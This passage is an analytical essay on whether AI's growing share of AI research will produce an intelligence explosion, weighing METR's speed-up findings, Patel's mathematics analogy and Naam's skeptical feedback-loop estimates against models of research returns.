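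The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra's best guess for the current speed-up in labor is therefore about 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report. If that speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's finding is good evidence for a large initial speed-up, but weaker evidence about r. A jump in research labor makes progress faster even if returns are poor. With an r of 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's median case, for example, progress begins at eight times the old pace, but each doubling takes at least 15% longer than the one before. To estimate r, METR would need to see how the pace changes as software improves further, after accounting for growth in staff and compute. METR did look for obstacles, and Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating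 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) is that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica's summary limits this conclusion to the next year.

### The case for fast acceleration

Davidson has defended the possibility of a fast takeoff against the evidence on scale, arguing that growing compute probably inflates r only a little. With other values at their medians, his simulation with Houlden gives about three years of progress in one year even if r is not above 1. His argument therefore depends on gains continuing for long enough after the initial jump, even if they don't multiply perfectly.

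The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects more in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and expects the resulting acceleration to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's assessment, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026.

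Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has gone from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI does this largely by persisting and by connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Critics such as Toby Ord reply that there is little evidence it can ask powerful new questions. Patel accepts that this matters in mathematics, where the goal is understanding, but thinks it matters much less in AI research. A lab mostly wants a recipe that trains better models, and it can use one without knowing why it works.

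Patel's example is the Transformer. Drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, he argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already knew that attention was important. If AI is good at finding combinations like this, it could find complements that human researchers miss when they test one change at a time, and that would raise r.

The analogy with proofs is weaker when it comes to how improvements combine. Unlike a proof, which stays valid however many other theorems AI proves, a training improvement can lose its value when a lab adds another. AI can also check many proofs with little compute, but a lab may need a large training run to learn whether an architecture works at scale. Patel's evidence therefore supports the claim that there will be more ideas better than the claim that each new idea will add as much as the last.

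### The case against

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, impressive AI output brings sharply diminishing returns, and labs need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace. Better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

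Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but his gap of 5 to 10 times is much larger than theirs. Their 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to be about 1.7 times stronger. With the same r and the same 16-point rise in capability, Naam's gap would mean that AI had made research as a whole only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is possible, since engineers' reports of a 4x speed-up cover their own tasks and leave out the time and compute that experiments take.

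Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. In an assessment published six weeks later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This makes the low end of that productivity range hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Under Cotra's assumptions, a 10x speed-up in labor raises research effort about 3.2-fold. Spread over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues used, that is about 7% per point, less than half of what their model requires when r is 1. The per-point increase would be lower if Anthropic's models have gained more points since then.

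But averaging over all 16 points may hide a recent change. Agents contributed little to research at the start of that period, and Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose mostly during 2026. If the whole 3.2-fold increase came with the last eight points, each point raised research effort by about 14%, which is almost enough to meet the condition. That increase would be twice what the condition requires if r is 2.1, and about a fifth too small if r is 0.83.
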